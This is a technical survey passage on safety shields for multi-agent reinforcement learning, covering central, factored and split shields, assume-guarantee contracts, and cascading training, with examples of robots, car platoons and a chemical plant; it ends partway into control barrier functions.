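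The other option is to keep the learned strategy and check it exhaustively. The 2015 version of the tool could not do this, because it could run exact checks only on strategies from the exact solver. *Correctness-guaranteed strategy synthesis and compression for multi-agent autonomous systems* (Gu, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that can. The researchers state that learning-based methods do not formally guarantee correctness, so their method first learns a plan for a group of machines and then examines every run possible under that plan. During the check, it marks the entries in the plan that the machines actually use. Deleting the rest shrank some plans to 0.05% of their original size without losing the properties the check had established.

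For the construction site, the property to check would be

A[] !Contract_Breached under Safe2

which means that no run under the learned strategy ever sets the breach flag. This also requires a simpler battery model. In one of the example models of Gu and colleagues, fuel is an ordinary variable that changes only when a machine takes a transition, and the batteries on the construction site could work the same way. If the new model sometimes stops a clock, for example to measure only the time a machine spends working, UPPAAL's *Options Menu* warns that the analysis also includes behaviour that the model cannot produce. The tool may then report a violation that could never happen. A result without violations is still a proof, because the analysis covers everything the model can do and more.

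If Safe2 failed a check, the check would produce a run that breaks a contract. The designers would then have to change the penalties, retrain and check again, with no assurance that the next strategy would pass. The exact solver avoids this repetition, but it has to consider every choice the machines could make, while a check of Safe2 follows only the choices the strategy makes. For a system as small as three machines and one charger, it would be sensible to try the exact solver first.

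## How can one rule be divided among machines that decide separately?

If the exact solver succeeded on the construction site, it would produce one shield for all three machines. This central shield would have to run on a computer that every machine can reach at every step. The machines send their proposed actions, the shield checks the combination, and each machine waits for the reply before it moves. If the radio link or the computer fails, all the machines lose their masks at once, and stopping them all may not be safe either. A central shield is also hard to scale because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of machines.

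If each machine runs its own copy of the central shield, the system no longer needs a central computer, but the machines still need to exchange messages. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives two reasons. First, the safe actions of one machine can depend on what the others choose in the same step, as when a rule requires an even number of machines to take a certain action. Second, the copies can lose track of the shield's state. Suppose several machines each control a valve, and water flows through an open valve only some of the time. A machine that sees no flow from another valve cannot tell whether that valve is closed or open but dry, and a rule about how long valves stay open treats these cases differently.

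### The first shields for several learners

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) presented what they describe as the first safety guarantees for several machines that learn together. Their central shield replaces unsafe joint actions, changing the actions of as few machines as possible. Suppose two robots are in neighbouring cells of a corridor, and the first chooses to stay while the second chooses to move into the first one's cell. The shield makes the second robot stay too, and only that robot gets a penalty. The shield's model needs only the distance between the robots, so the robots still have to learn where the walls and targets are.

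The researchers tested the shield on four grid maps, where two robots had to reach their targets without colliding. Without a shield, they also tried raising the penalty for collisions. Simple independent Q-learners still collided, and on two maps they learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. A more advanced algorithm, CQ-learning, takes the other robot into account only where conflicts arise. It did much better but still did not avoid every collision. The table shows its results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten test episodes in each of ten training runs:

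| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield: steps | No shield: collisions | Central shield: steps | Factored shield: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions, and the robots needed fewer steps with the central shield on three of the four maps. But the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps.

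Their solution was the factored shield in the last column. It consists of several small shields, each guarding one region, here a block of 3 × 3 cells. To cross a border, a robot sends one shield a request to leave and the other a request to join. If either shield rejects its request, the robot stays where it is. A shield therefore cannot let a second robot enter a cell on the assumption that the first is about to leave it, because the neighbouring shield might reject the first robot's request.

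Factored shields made it possible to test four machines with a deep-learning algorithm in two navigation tasks. During 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded learners collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while the learners with factored shields never collided. The unshielded learners earned more reward in the second task, which is less surprising given that a collision reduced their reward by only 1 point.

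The robots still have to communicate with the shields, and the researchers drew the regions by hand. Brorholt and colleagues also point out that factored shields save much computation only if very few machines ever interact. If all the machines could be in one region at once, its shield would have to handle as many combinations as a central shield. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes shields that split and merge during a run instead of covering fixed regions.

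### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues removed the communication. Finding local shields directly is hard, and in some cases possibly undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could always find the answer. They therefore start from a finished central shield and split it into one mask per machine for every situation. Take the charger example with both machines at distance 2 and 3 units of battery each, where only "both work" is unsafe. The algorithm could go through these steps:

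1. Pick any safe joint action, for example "both move closer". Each machine's mask now contains "move closer".
2. Try adding "work" to A's mask. This would also permit "A works, B moves closer", which is safe, so the action goes in.
3. Try adding "work" to B's mask. This would permit "A moves closer, B works", which is safe, but also "both work", which leads to a dead end. B's mask stays as it is.

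A may now work or move closer, while B has to move closer. Melcer and colleagues compare this to a right of way, which B would have had if the algorithm had tried B's actions first. The order is arbitrary, and the algorithm does not use the rewards.

The algorithm also rejects any action that could leave a machine unsure of the shield's state, as in the valve example. The machines can then track that state from what they observe, without messages. This version of the method requires all machines to work from the same observations. Two papers address machines that observe different things: *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) and *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026).

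The 2022 paper contains a proof that the local shields together enforce every rule the central shield enforces. They also permitted almost as many actions in the experiments on the four grid maps. Of the 25 joint actions available to two robots with five actions each, the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the split shield 22.07. These averages slightly understate how restrictive the split is when the robots are close together, because it removes no permitted actions when they are far apart. At close range, the split shield lets at most one robot move into a contested cell.

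After 2.5 million training steps, robots with either shield had no collisions in testing. Unshielded robots also had none on two maps when they always started from the same cells, but on the ISR map they averaged 12.3 in 100 test episodes. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently gave better results, which is broadly fair, although the split shield scored lower in six of the eight settings. The largest gap was on the Pentagon map with random starting positions, where robots scored 80.3 with the split shield and 88.4 with the central one.

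A second experiment used two particles with momentum, which have to brake well before they meet. In the hardest version, the learners saw only each other's relative position, not their speed. They broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 episodes without a shield, and never with either shield. A shield has a memory, so it can work out the speed from successive positions.

These experiments show that two machines can do without messages with little loss, but not that the method works for large groups, because the algorithm needs a central shield as its input. Computing the central shield for the grid maps took about five minutes and splitting it took less than 30 seconds, so the method still requires the slower step.

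### What splitting loses

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem to two machines that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1,1) is unsafe, and (1,0) earns the team the most:

| | Machine 2 chooses 0 | Machine 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
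| **Machine 1 chooses 1** | safe and best | unsafe |

Two separate masks cannot permit exactly the three safe combinations, because they permit every combination of their entries. The permitted cells always form a rectangle, but the three safe cells form an L.

The most cautious approach permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other machine does. Neither machine may then choose 1, since the other might choose 1 as well. This leaves only (0,0), so the team loses its best option even though that option is safe.

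A commitment from one machine can restore the best combination, (1,0). If machine 2 commits to always choosing 0, machine 1 may choose either number, and the masks permit (0,0) and (1,0). If machine 1 commits to 0 instead, the masks permit (0,0) and (0,1), which is just as safe but excludes the best combination. An algorithm that arbitrarily chooses which machine commits could produce either result.

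The charger example has the same shape when both machines are at distance 2 with 3 units, with "work" as 1 and "move closer" as 0. If both move closer, they reach a state that is harder to divide, with each machine at distance 1 with 2 units:

| | B works | B moves closer |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | both at distance 1 with 1 unit: dead end | safe |
| **A moves closer** | safe | both at the charger: forbidden |

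Exactly one of the two machines has to go to the charger. Neither going nor continuing to work is safe against every choice by the other machine, so the cautious approach leaves both masks empty. Local shields can handle this state only by fixing in advance which machine goes and which keeps working.

### A chain of promises

Brorholt and colleagues compute the local shields directly, without first building a central one. They put the machines in an order and let each machine rely only on promises by machines earlier in that order. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "as long as A holds, machine M guarantees G". The rule is:

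⟨nothing⟩ machine 1 ⟨G₁⟩

⟨G₁⟩ machine 2 ⟨G₂⟩

⟨G₁ and G₂⟩ machine 3 ⟨G₃⟩

and so on up to machine n. If every line holds, the machines together keep all the promises G₁ to Gₙ. If these promises imply the rule for the whole site, the site keeps its rule.

The argument takes the machines in order. Machine 1 satisfies G₁ whatever the others do. Machine 2 satisfies G₂ because it can rely on G₁, and machine 3 can rely on both G₁ and G₂. No guarantee depends on itself, directly or through another machine.

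Engineers normally use such rules to check finished components. Here the machines have not learned their policies yet, so there is nothing to check. The solver instead looks for a shield that makes machine i keep Gᵢ under any policy. It does this in three steps:

1. Remove from the model everything that the earlier promises rule out.
2. Project the model onto the variables that machine i can see, which means dropping all the others.
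3. Solve the safety game for Gᵢ on the small model that remains.

Projection needs care because each state of the small model stands for many states of the full one. Brorholt and colleagues show this with the same L shape, in which two variables can each be 0 or 1 and only (1,1) is unsafe. A machine that sees only the first variable cannot tell (1,0) from (1,1). If it treated 1 as safe because (1,0) is safe, and the other machine did the same for the second variable, together they could reach (1,1). A small state therefore counts as safe only if every full state it stands for is safe. This rule makes the local shields sound, but without promises it may leave no local shield at all.

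For the charger, machine 1 could guarantee to be there in every fourth step and at no other time. It can do this on its own by leaving, working for two steps at distance 1 and coming back. Machine 2 relies on this guarantee and may use the charger in any other step. The machines need a common clock, but they don't have to exchange messages or observe each other's batteries. Each local model has 15 × 4 = 60 states. The reduction in states grows with the number of machines. If five machines each use every fifth step, each local model has 75 states, while a central shield has to cover 759,375. However, machine 1 can no longer charge early or late, even when the charger is free.

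### The car platoon

The main test case of Brorholt and colleagues is a platoon of ten cars, numbered from back to front. The front car, number 10, drives at random, and the other nine learn. Once a second, each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. Each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The rule is that every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 m. When two cars collide, both stop and can no longer be controlled.

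If each car is responsible for the gap in front of it and no car makes further promises, only the last car in the platoon has a local shield. Any other car might be hit from behind, and it would then stand still while the car in front reversed into it or drove out of range. Letting the car see the gap behind it does not help, because it cannot stop the car behind from closing that gap.

The division starts at the back of the chain. No car is behind car 1, so its contract can guarantee the gap to car 2 without relying on any other car. Car 2's contract assumes that car 1 will not hit it and makes the same guarantee about car 3, and so on to car 9. Human drivers reason in much the same way.

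A small calculation shows what such a shield permits. Suppose two cars drive at 10 m/s, and the car in front changes its speed only by the three accelerations. If the rear car accelerates just as the front one brakes, it is 4 m/s faster a second later. From then on it can brake only as hard as the car in front, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars are reversing at 10 m/s. By then they are 42 m closer. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is above 42 m. By the same reasoning, holding the speed requires more than 20 m, and with a smaller gap the car has to brake. Similar limits apply near 200 m, where braking is unsafe from 178 m and holding the speed from 190 m. (The study divides speeds and distances into discrete values, so its own thresholds may differ.)

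The nine learning cars observe the same kinds of variables and have to meet the same kind of guarantee, so one shield serves them all. Computing it took 6.5 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to compute a central shield for only three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the computation complete. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 m to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local one took 3 seconds.

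### Training one machine after another

Shields keep the cars safe while they learn, but each car's surroundings still change as the others learn. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by training the cars one at a time, which they call cascading learning.

A dependency graph determines the training order. One machine depends on another if the second machine's choices can change the probability of what the first observes. Car 9 depends only on the front car, which does not learn, so car 9 trains first. Its policy then stays fixed while car 8 trains, and so on to the back. The cars that have not trained yet choose at random, which does not affect the cars ahead of them.

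The shields make it possible to train the cars in order from front to back. Without them, a car could hit the one in front and so affect what that car observes, which would create loops in the graph. The promises run in the opposite direction, from back to front.

Each car therefore trains in the conditions it will later meet. Brorholt and colleagues prove that any sequence of observations has the same probability in training as in operation, when every car follows its final policy. The learning problem is also much smaller, because the learner chooses among one car's three actions instead of the 19,683 joint actions of nine cars.

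They also prove that the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can make one machine better off without making another worse off. This holds only if each machine has a unique best policy and the learner finds it. Any change to the first machine's policy then makes that machine worse off, because its policy was the only best one. Given the first machine's policy, any change to the second machine's policy makes the second machine worse off, and so on for the remaining machines.

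A Pareto-optimal result can still be bad for the group as a whole. Suppose that when car 9 drives smoothly, its penalty is 5 and the penalty for the car behind it is 10. When car 9 drives abruptly, the penalties are 4 and 20. Car 9 trains first and considers only its own penalty, so it learns to drive abruptly, and the total is 24 instead of 15. This result is still Pareto optimal because switching to smooth driving would raise car 9's penalty by one. The first machine to train gets the behavior it prefers, and the theorem does not limit how much this raises the others' penalties.

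### How well the machines learned

In the platoon, a car's penalty is the sum of its gaps to the car in front over 100 seconds, so closer driving is better. The second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units. Each unit has a tank and decides every half second which of its three inflows to open. Units can take material from other units for free or buy it from outside providers at changing prices. No tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

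Unit 9 cannot satisfy this rule on its own, because its one outside provider is too small for the highest demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore gave every unit a stronger guarantee to meet, that its tank never runs empty or overflows. Units 1 to 3 depend on no other unit, units 4 and 5 depend on those three, and so on down to units 9 and 10. Training again goes in the opposite order, starting with unit 10. Once upstream tanks cannot run dry, a unit only has to handle what downstream units and consumers draw from it.

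| | Platoon | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that learn | 9 | 10 |
| Time to compute the local shields | 6.5 seconds | under 1 second |
| Lowest cost, shielded and trained in sequence | 26,435 | 172 |
| Shielded, one learner for all machines | barely below the random 71,871 | 292 |
| Lowest cost, MAPPO without a shield | 16,854 | 291 |

With one gap reading per second, the platoon's costs correspond to an average gap of about 29 m after the cars train in sequence and 80 m when shielded cars choose at random. The first two learning methods in the table used the same shields and the same total number of training episodes, so their results differ because of how the machines learned.

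MAPPO, a leading algorithm for several learners, is harder to compare because it had no shield and learned in a different way. Its best platoon policy kept the cars about 19 m apart on average, but at the risk of a crash. Its results also varied widely between training runs, and many of its policies had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mainly from crash penalties. To set the penalty, Brorholt and colleagues started at 100 and doubled it until safety got worse again, which led them to 1,600 per unsafe step. Even with this tuning, a significant number of runs contained violations, while the shielded cars had none. The study does not include a shielded MAPPO, which would have shown how much of the gap in the plant comes from the shields and how much from training in sequence.

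### Hand-written promises and loops

The solver computes the shields, but people have to write the promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this "an art" and leave automating it to future work, perhaps by trial and error with a genetic algorithm. In the platoon, the promises repeat the rule for each gap. The plant was harder because someone had to notice that unit 9 needs full tanks upstream, which the rule does not mention. If a promise is too weak, a later machine may have no shield. If it is too strong, the machine that makes it may be unable to keep it, or may have to give up useful, harmless actions.

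The dependencies must also not form a loop. Suppose each of two loaders promises to stay out of the passage as long as the other keeps its promise. If both drive in at the same moment, neither has violated its own contract, because each promise held only if the other was kept. Putting the loaders in order prevents this, because the first has to keep its promise unconditionally. But the order also fixes which loader has to give way, even when the opposite order would move more gravel.

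Training in sequence has a similar condition. The algorithm stops with an error if the dependency graph contains a loop. The construction site's graph would contain one, because its machines wait for one another at the charging station and during loading. A chain of promises might still keep such a site safe, but no machine could finish its training before the others began. Adalat and colleagues do without the order and check all the promises together.

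## Can machines rely on each other's promises at the same time?

They can, if someone checks all the promises together before the machines start. Without this check, two machines can both break their promises, even if each would keep its promise as long as the other did.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two simple programs to show that mutual promises can hold in one case and fail in another. Each program holds a number, initially 0, and only copies the other program's number into it. Suppose each guarantees that its number will always be 0, assuming that the other's will be. Both programs satisfy this contract, and both numbers stay at 0. Now suppose each guarantees that its number will eventually be 1, assuming that the other's will be. Both programs satisfy this contract too, because a program that copies a 1 will hold a 1. But neither number ever changes from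 0, so both promises fail.

The first promise is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A safety promise can fail only at a particular step, so one of the programs would have to change its number first, while the other was still keeping its promise. A liveness promise has no such step, so neither program is ever the first to break it. Similarly, if a loader starts its engine only once a transporter arrives, and the transporter sets off only once the loader's engine is running, they will wait for each other forever.

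Machines can still make liveness promises if the promises don't form a circle. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* gives an example with a car's emergency braking system. The car's contract assumes that a supervising program will command it to move again and again. The supervisor guarantees this, assuming that the road is clear again and again, and the car makes no liveness promise in return. Such assumptions need careful wording. An earlier version of the road assumption required only that urgent hazards keep ending and that warnings keep ending, so the two could alternate forever and the car would never move.

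### One step longer

Safety promises can also fail together if their timing is wrong. The two loaders from the previous section each promise to stay out of the passage for as long as the other does. Under the formula g **W** ¬a, a loader must keep its guarantee g only in the steps before its assumption a fails. If both drive in at step 5, both assumptions fail in that step, so the loaders collide even though both have satisfied their contracts.

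Abadi and Lamport close this gap by requiring the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. As a formula, this is

g **W** (g ∧ ¬a)

so g must hold up to and including the first step in which a fails. If both loaders drive in at step 5, both are now in breach, because each could still rely on the other's promise up to step 4. The circle no longer does any harm. Both promises hold in step 0, since neither can have failed earlier. If both have held up to step t, both must hold in step t + 1. So they always hold.

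Some safeguard of this kind is necessary. Under the plain circular rule, two machines keep both p₁ and p₂ if the first keeps p₁ whenever p₂ holds and the second keeps p₂ whenever p₁ holds. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) gives a short counterexample. If p₁ and p₂ both mean "there is no collision", each premise becomes "if there is no collision, there is no collision", which is true of every machine. The rule would then prove that two machines that can do anything at all never collide, which is false.

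A circular rule therefore needs a side condition that excludes such cases. Ideally, an engineer could check this condition for one machine at a time, and it would never exclude a case in which the promises hold. Maier proves that no sound circular rule can have both advantages. The theorem concerns the verification of finished systems, but designers of shields face a similar choice. Brorholt and colleagues chain promises without any circles, which lets the solver handle one machine at a time. Adalat and colleagues allow circles, but their solver has to consider all the machines at once.

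### Certifying the promises together

Adalat and colleagues use "contract" for a complete set of promises, one for each machine. Every promise is a safety property, and each machine may assume that all the others keep theirs. To find out whether a contract works, their method goes through these steps:

1. Write each machine's promise as a formula of temporal logic.
2. Turn each formula into a monitor and combine all the monitors with the model of the site. A state of the combined model is (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the site and qᵢ is the state of machine i's monitor.
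3. Discard every state in which any monitor is in its bad state.
4. In each remaining state, look for a set of masks, one per machine, that gives every machine at least one action. Every combination of permitted actions must lead only to states that have not been discarded. If no such masks exist, discard the state.
5. Repeat step 4 until a round discards nothing.

The result is the largest set W that satisfies

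W = { x : no monitor is bad in x, and there are non-empty masks M₁, …, Mₙ such that every outcome of every joint action in M₁ × … × Mₙ lies in W }

This is the same kind of fixed point as for a central shield, but with masks instead of single joint actions. In the charger example, the cautious approach left both masks empty when the machines were at distance 1 with 2 units of battery each. Step 4 finds two solutions in that state, "A works, B moves closer" and the reverse, so the state stays in W.

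A mask may contain a single action, so one safe joint action is enough to keep a state. The method therefore keeps every state that a central shield for the same promises would keep, but the machines lose some of the joint actions in those states. When several sets of masks work, the solver chooses the one with the most permitted actions in total. It breaks ties by the number of joint actions, and then by a fixed order.

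A contract is certified if it meets two conditions:

- The promises together imply the rule for the whole site.
- The starting state is in W.

The first condition fails if the promises are too weak, and the second fails if the machines cannot keep them from the start.

The safety proof is the same induction as for a central shield. A run starts in W because of the second condition, and it stays there because the solver has checked every combination of actions that the masks permit. No monitor is bad in any state of W, so every machine keeps its promise at every step. The first condition then guarantees that the site keeps its rule.

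The masks still depend on each other. At the charger, A's mask allows only working because B's allows only moving closer, and vice versa. This is harmless because the solver fixes both masks at the same time and checks the one combination they permit. Neither machine needs to check whether the other is keeping its promise while the site is running.

However, each machine must know its own mask, though not the masks of the others. Adalat and colleagues therefore also require that a machine can work out its mask from the active contract and its own past observations. This condition is hard to meet when machines see different parts of a site. Yang and Yoshida address that case with local shields that take past interactions into account, because the current observation alone may not be enough.

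The method needs a central computer only for preparation, not during operation. Its model contains every machine and its monitor, so it grows as fast as the model for a central shield.

### Holding the door

The clearest example in the paper is a task called Pressure Plate. Three robots move on a grid of 7 × 4 cells with two doors. Each door is open only while a particular robot, its holder, stands on a pressure plate. The third robot, the runner, has to pass through the doors to reach a goal. The rule is that, until the runner reaches the goal, it must have an open route back to the near side of any door it is in or beyond.

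The runner cannot keep this rule by itself. If it enters a doorway and the holder steps off the plate, the door closes and blocks the way back. A local shield that must be safe whatever the holders do therefore has to keep the runner out of both doorways, so the runner never reaches the goal.

The certified contract consists of three promises:

- Holder 0 never abandons its plate before the runner reaches the goal.
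- Holder 1 promises the same for its own plate.
- The runner always keeps a way back.

The promises imply the rule because the runner's promise is the rule. The holders' promises let the runner cross without breaking its own.

Suppose holder 0 is on its plate and the runner is in front of the open door. Each robot can wait or move in one of four directions. For simplicity, assume that no wall blocks the holder and that only one of the runner's moves leads into the doorway. There are two ways to choose large, safe masks for these two robots:

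| | Holder's actions | Runner's actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner stays outside | all 5 | 4 | 9 |
| The holder stays on the plate | 1 (wait) | all 5 | 6 |

Without the holder's promise, the solver would choose the first row because its total is larger. The masks would be safe, but the runner would never get through. With the promise, any move off the plate puts the holder's monitor in its bad state, so only the second row remains and the runner may enter. The promise forbids four of the holder's actions but makes the task possible. This is why Adalat and colleagues judge contracts by the reward the machines earn under them rather than by how many actions the masks permit.

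The rule protects the runner only from walls and closed doors. When the model checks for a way back, it ignores the other robots, so a robot standing in the only corridor could block the runner without breaking the rule.

### Choosing a contract by its results

A site may have many certified contracts, and it is hard to tell in advance which one lets the machines work best. Adalat and colleagues certify a library of contracts before training and treat the choice among them as a bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Here the contracts are the slot machines, and playing one means training the site's machines under its masks for a block of five or ten episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task. The payout is the average reward per machine at the site during that block.

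The algorithm first tries every contract once. After that, it picks the one with the highest value of

m + β √( ln(1 + N) / n )

where m is the contract's average payout so far, n is the number of blocks it has had, and N is the total number of blocks (or 1 if the total is smaller). The second term is a bonus for contracts that the algorithm has rarely tried, and β sets its size. After each block, the algorithm multiplies the weight of all earlier results by 0.95, both in the averages and in the counts. Old results become unreliable because the machines keep learning, and a contract may have scored badly only because they were still beginners.

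Suppose contract X has an average of 0.60 and a count of 8, contract Y has an average of 0.55 and a count of 0.5, and β is 1. The bonus is 0.53 for X and 2.12 for Y, so Y gets the next block. The discount also keeps N from exceeding 20, so the bonuses never shrink to zero. If the averages stayed at 0.60 and 0.55, X, the better contract, would get only about 55% of the blocks in the long run. With averages this close, someone would have to choose one contract and keep it once training ends.

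Safety doesn't depend on how well the algorithm chooses, because every contract in the library is certified. But the machines may change contracts only between episodes, because each episode starts in a state that every contract in the library covers. In Pressure Plate, a second contract could have the holders promise nothing and the runner promise never to enter a doorway. This contract implies the rule, and the robots can keep it from the start. But if they switched to it while the runner was beyond a door, the holders would be free to leave and the runner would be trapped. The second contract's proof doesn't rule this out, because the robots would be outside its safe set when they switched.

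The machines therefore need to communicate briefly between blocks to agree on the contract and add up their rewards, but not during an episode. A real site can't simply be reset, so the operator would have to bring all the machines to a certified starting state, for example parked and fully charged at the end of a shift, before changing the contract.

### What the optimality theorem requires

Adalat and colleagues also prove that splitting the rule into promises need not reduce the reward. The best result under the contract library equals the best safe result overall if at least one contract in the library permits every action that the best rule-keeping joint policy takes, in every state it reaches.

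Every policy that stays within certified masks is safe, so none can outperform the best safe policy. The best safe policy is also available, because one contract permits it.

The condition is hard to meet. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the library would have to include the contract in which machine 2 commits to 0. For larger tasks, Adalat and colleagues describe a contract that would always be sufficient. It permits each machine only the action that the best policy takes in each state. To write it, the designers need formulas that can distinguish a machine's actions, and the search has to cover formulas that are complex enough. They would also have to know the best policy already, or include its contract among the candidates by luck.

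A sufficient library makes the best policy available, but the theorem does not show that the machines will learn that policy or that the bandit algorithm will settle on the right contract. Adalat and colleagues state that they have no convergence guarantee for the algorithm.

### The experiments

The study covers six simulated tasks and 15 learning methods. Eight methods had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two used contracts. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting three times, for one million steps per run.

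| Task | Learning machines | Rule | Candidate contracts | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | 3 | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 2 | An empty robot doesn't block one that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |
| Connector | 2 | Nobody blocks a route reserved for another | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Trains | 2 | No train is ever deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
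| Foraging | 2 | Nobody tries to lift an item without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Car platoon | 2 | Every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |

Most of the candidate counts reflect the limit set on the search rather than the number of possible contracts. The researchers limited the search to 12,000 candidates for the platoon, 4,096 for three other tasks and one for Pressure Plate, and each of these counts is one higher than its limit. Only the warehouse search ended before reaching its limit.

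In Pressure Plate, the warehouse and Connector, there was no cautious local shield, meaning one whose masks are safe whatever the other machines do. Connector is the clearest example. One machine has a reserved cell on its route, and the rule is broken if the other machine enters it. The first machine cannot prevent this, so the second would have to promise to stay out until the first has reached its target. A contract can contain that promise. In Pressure Plate, the researchers gave the ordinary shielded learners the rule that keeps the runner out of all doorways, so it is no surprise that contracts did better there.

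In the other three tasks, the learners with contracts earned more reward than those with cautious local shields, and came close to the reward of a shielded learner that chose all the machines' actions centrally. This last comparison matters most because it suggests that the machines can act separately and lose little reward. The evidence is learning curves from three runs per method, which are enough to show large differences but not small ones.

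The 15 methods do not include the approach of Melcer and colleagues, who split a finished central shield. Because their algorithm starts from a safe joint action, it should give every machine at least one permitted action in the three difficult tasks too, as long as the machines can track the shield's state. The experiments therefore show that contracts are better than masks based on worst-case assumptions about the other machines, but not how much contracts add beyond a central shield split with an arbitrary right of way.

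According to the last column of the table, only one or two certified contracts per task, and none in the warehouse, required more of the machines than the rule itself. The others state the same rule in different ways or divide it up differently. Under the definitions above, the safe set depends only on what the promises require in total, so contracts with the same total requirement have the same safe set. Because the solver breaks ties in a fixed way, they also produce the same masks. If the count is complete, the bandit algorithm chose among at most three different shields in any task, and it had nothing to choose in the warehouse and in Pressure Plate. The results are therefore much better evidence for certifying promises together than for selecting contracts by reward.

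### Small models and handmade promises

The search also needs more human help than the numbers reflect. It combines facts such as "this holder has not abandoned its plate" or "this train yields to that one", which people had to think of and program beforehand. Each machine could have at most two promises at a time, and the formulas were short and did not use "weak until". For a new site, designers would still have to guess what kind of promise might help, much as they do for a chain.

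Four of the six rules concern traffic or cooperation. A robot that blocks a queue or fails to lift an item wastes time but injures nobody. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about rules for physical hazards, which usually need more detailed models of speed and distance. The proof works the same way for any safety property, provided the finite model includes every outcome that could affect a promise.

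Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields. With the same basic learning algorithm, the foraging task took 0.80 hours with contracts and 0.81 hours with cautious shields, and the platoon task took 0.73 hours with contracts and 0.77 hours with cautious shields. These times exclude building the library, the step whose running time grows fastest with the number of machines. For each candidate whose promises imply the rule, the solver has to work through the combined model of all machines.

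Other researchers have studied promises that a machine can keep to varying degrees, which Adalat and colleagues name as future work. *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) defines contracts that coordinate machines to achieve the best possible value of a shared goal, whatever their surroundings do. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) gives each subtask a deadline and a required probability of success. One of its tests also uses a maze with pressure plates and gates, but there a machine promises to reach a plate in time with a certain probability.

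The platoon best shows how far joint certification is from a realistic site. Brorholt and colleagues could not complete a central shield for three cars. Adalat and colleagues' solver also had to consider three cars together, including the leader, and it could do so because their model was far smaller. Speeds ranged from 0 to 2 and gaps went up to 20, which are a fifteenth and a tenth of the ranges in the earlier study.

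## How are distance and speed rules enforced in continuous motion?

The platoon model that Adalat and colleagues solved has only a handful of speeds and gaps. Real cars pass through every value in between, so a rule such as "stay 2 m apart" applies to infinitely many states, and no solver can check them one by one. Engineers can either group the states into finitely many cells and compute a shield for those cells, or measure the machines' margin from breaking the rule and limit how fast it may shrink.

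### Dividing the states into cells

A cell combines one interval for each variable, such as a gap between 3 and 4 m and a speed between 1 and 1.5 m/s. The solver finds the safe cells with the fixed-point method described earlier, and permits an action in a cell only if it leads from every point in that cell to a safe cell. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the cells is also a shield for the continuous system, provided the model of the cells includes every possible movement.

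Suppose the cells are 1 m wide and two machines decide every half second whether to close the gap at 0, 1 or 2 m/s. In the cell from 2 to 3 m, they may not approach at all, because the gap might be exactly 2 m. Machines 2.9 m apart therefore have to stop, although half a second at 1 m/s would still leave 2.4 m. Cells half as wide would permit this movement. But describing the relative motion of two vehicles in a plane can take five variables, and halving the interval for each variable multiplies the number of cells by 32.

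The shape of the cells also matters. A machine that circles a pillar crosses many square cells, but its distance from the centre hardly changes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes how to transform the state variables so that the cells fit the motion. Some systems have no usable grid without this step.

The shield also has to account for the time between decisions. Two machines whose paths cross may be 3 m apart at two consecutive decisions but closer in between. If decisions are 0.5 s apart, every moment is within 0.25 s of a decision. At a relative speed of at most 4 m/s, the distance between the machines can change by at most 1 m in that time, so requiring 3 m at every decision ensures at least 2 m throughout.

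### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For the 2 m rule, h can be the gap minus 2 m. The controller has to keep the rate of change of h above a limit:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the machines are to breaking the rule, the more slowly they may approach it. To see why h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(αt) and take the derivative:

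d/dt ( e^(αt) h ) = e^(αt) ( dh/dt + αh ) ≥ 0

The product never falls below its starting value h(0), so

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

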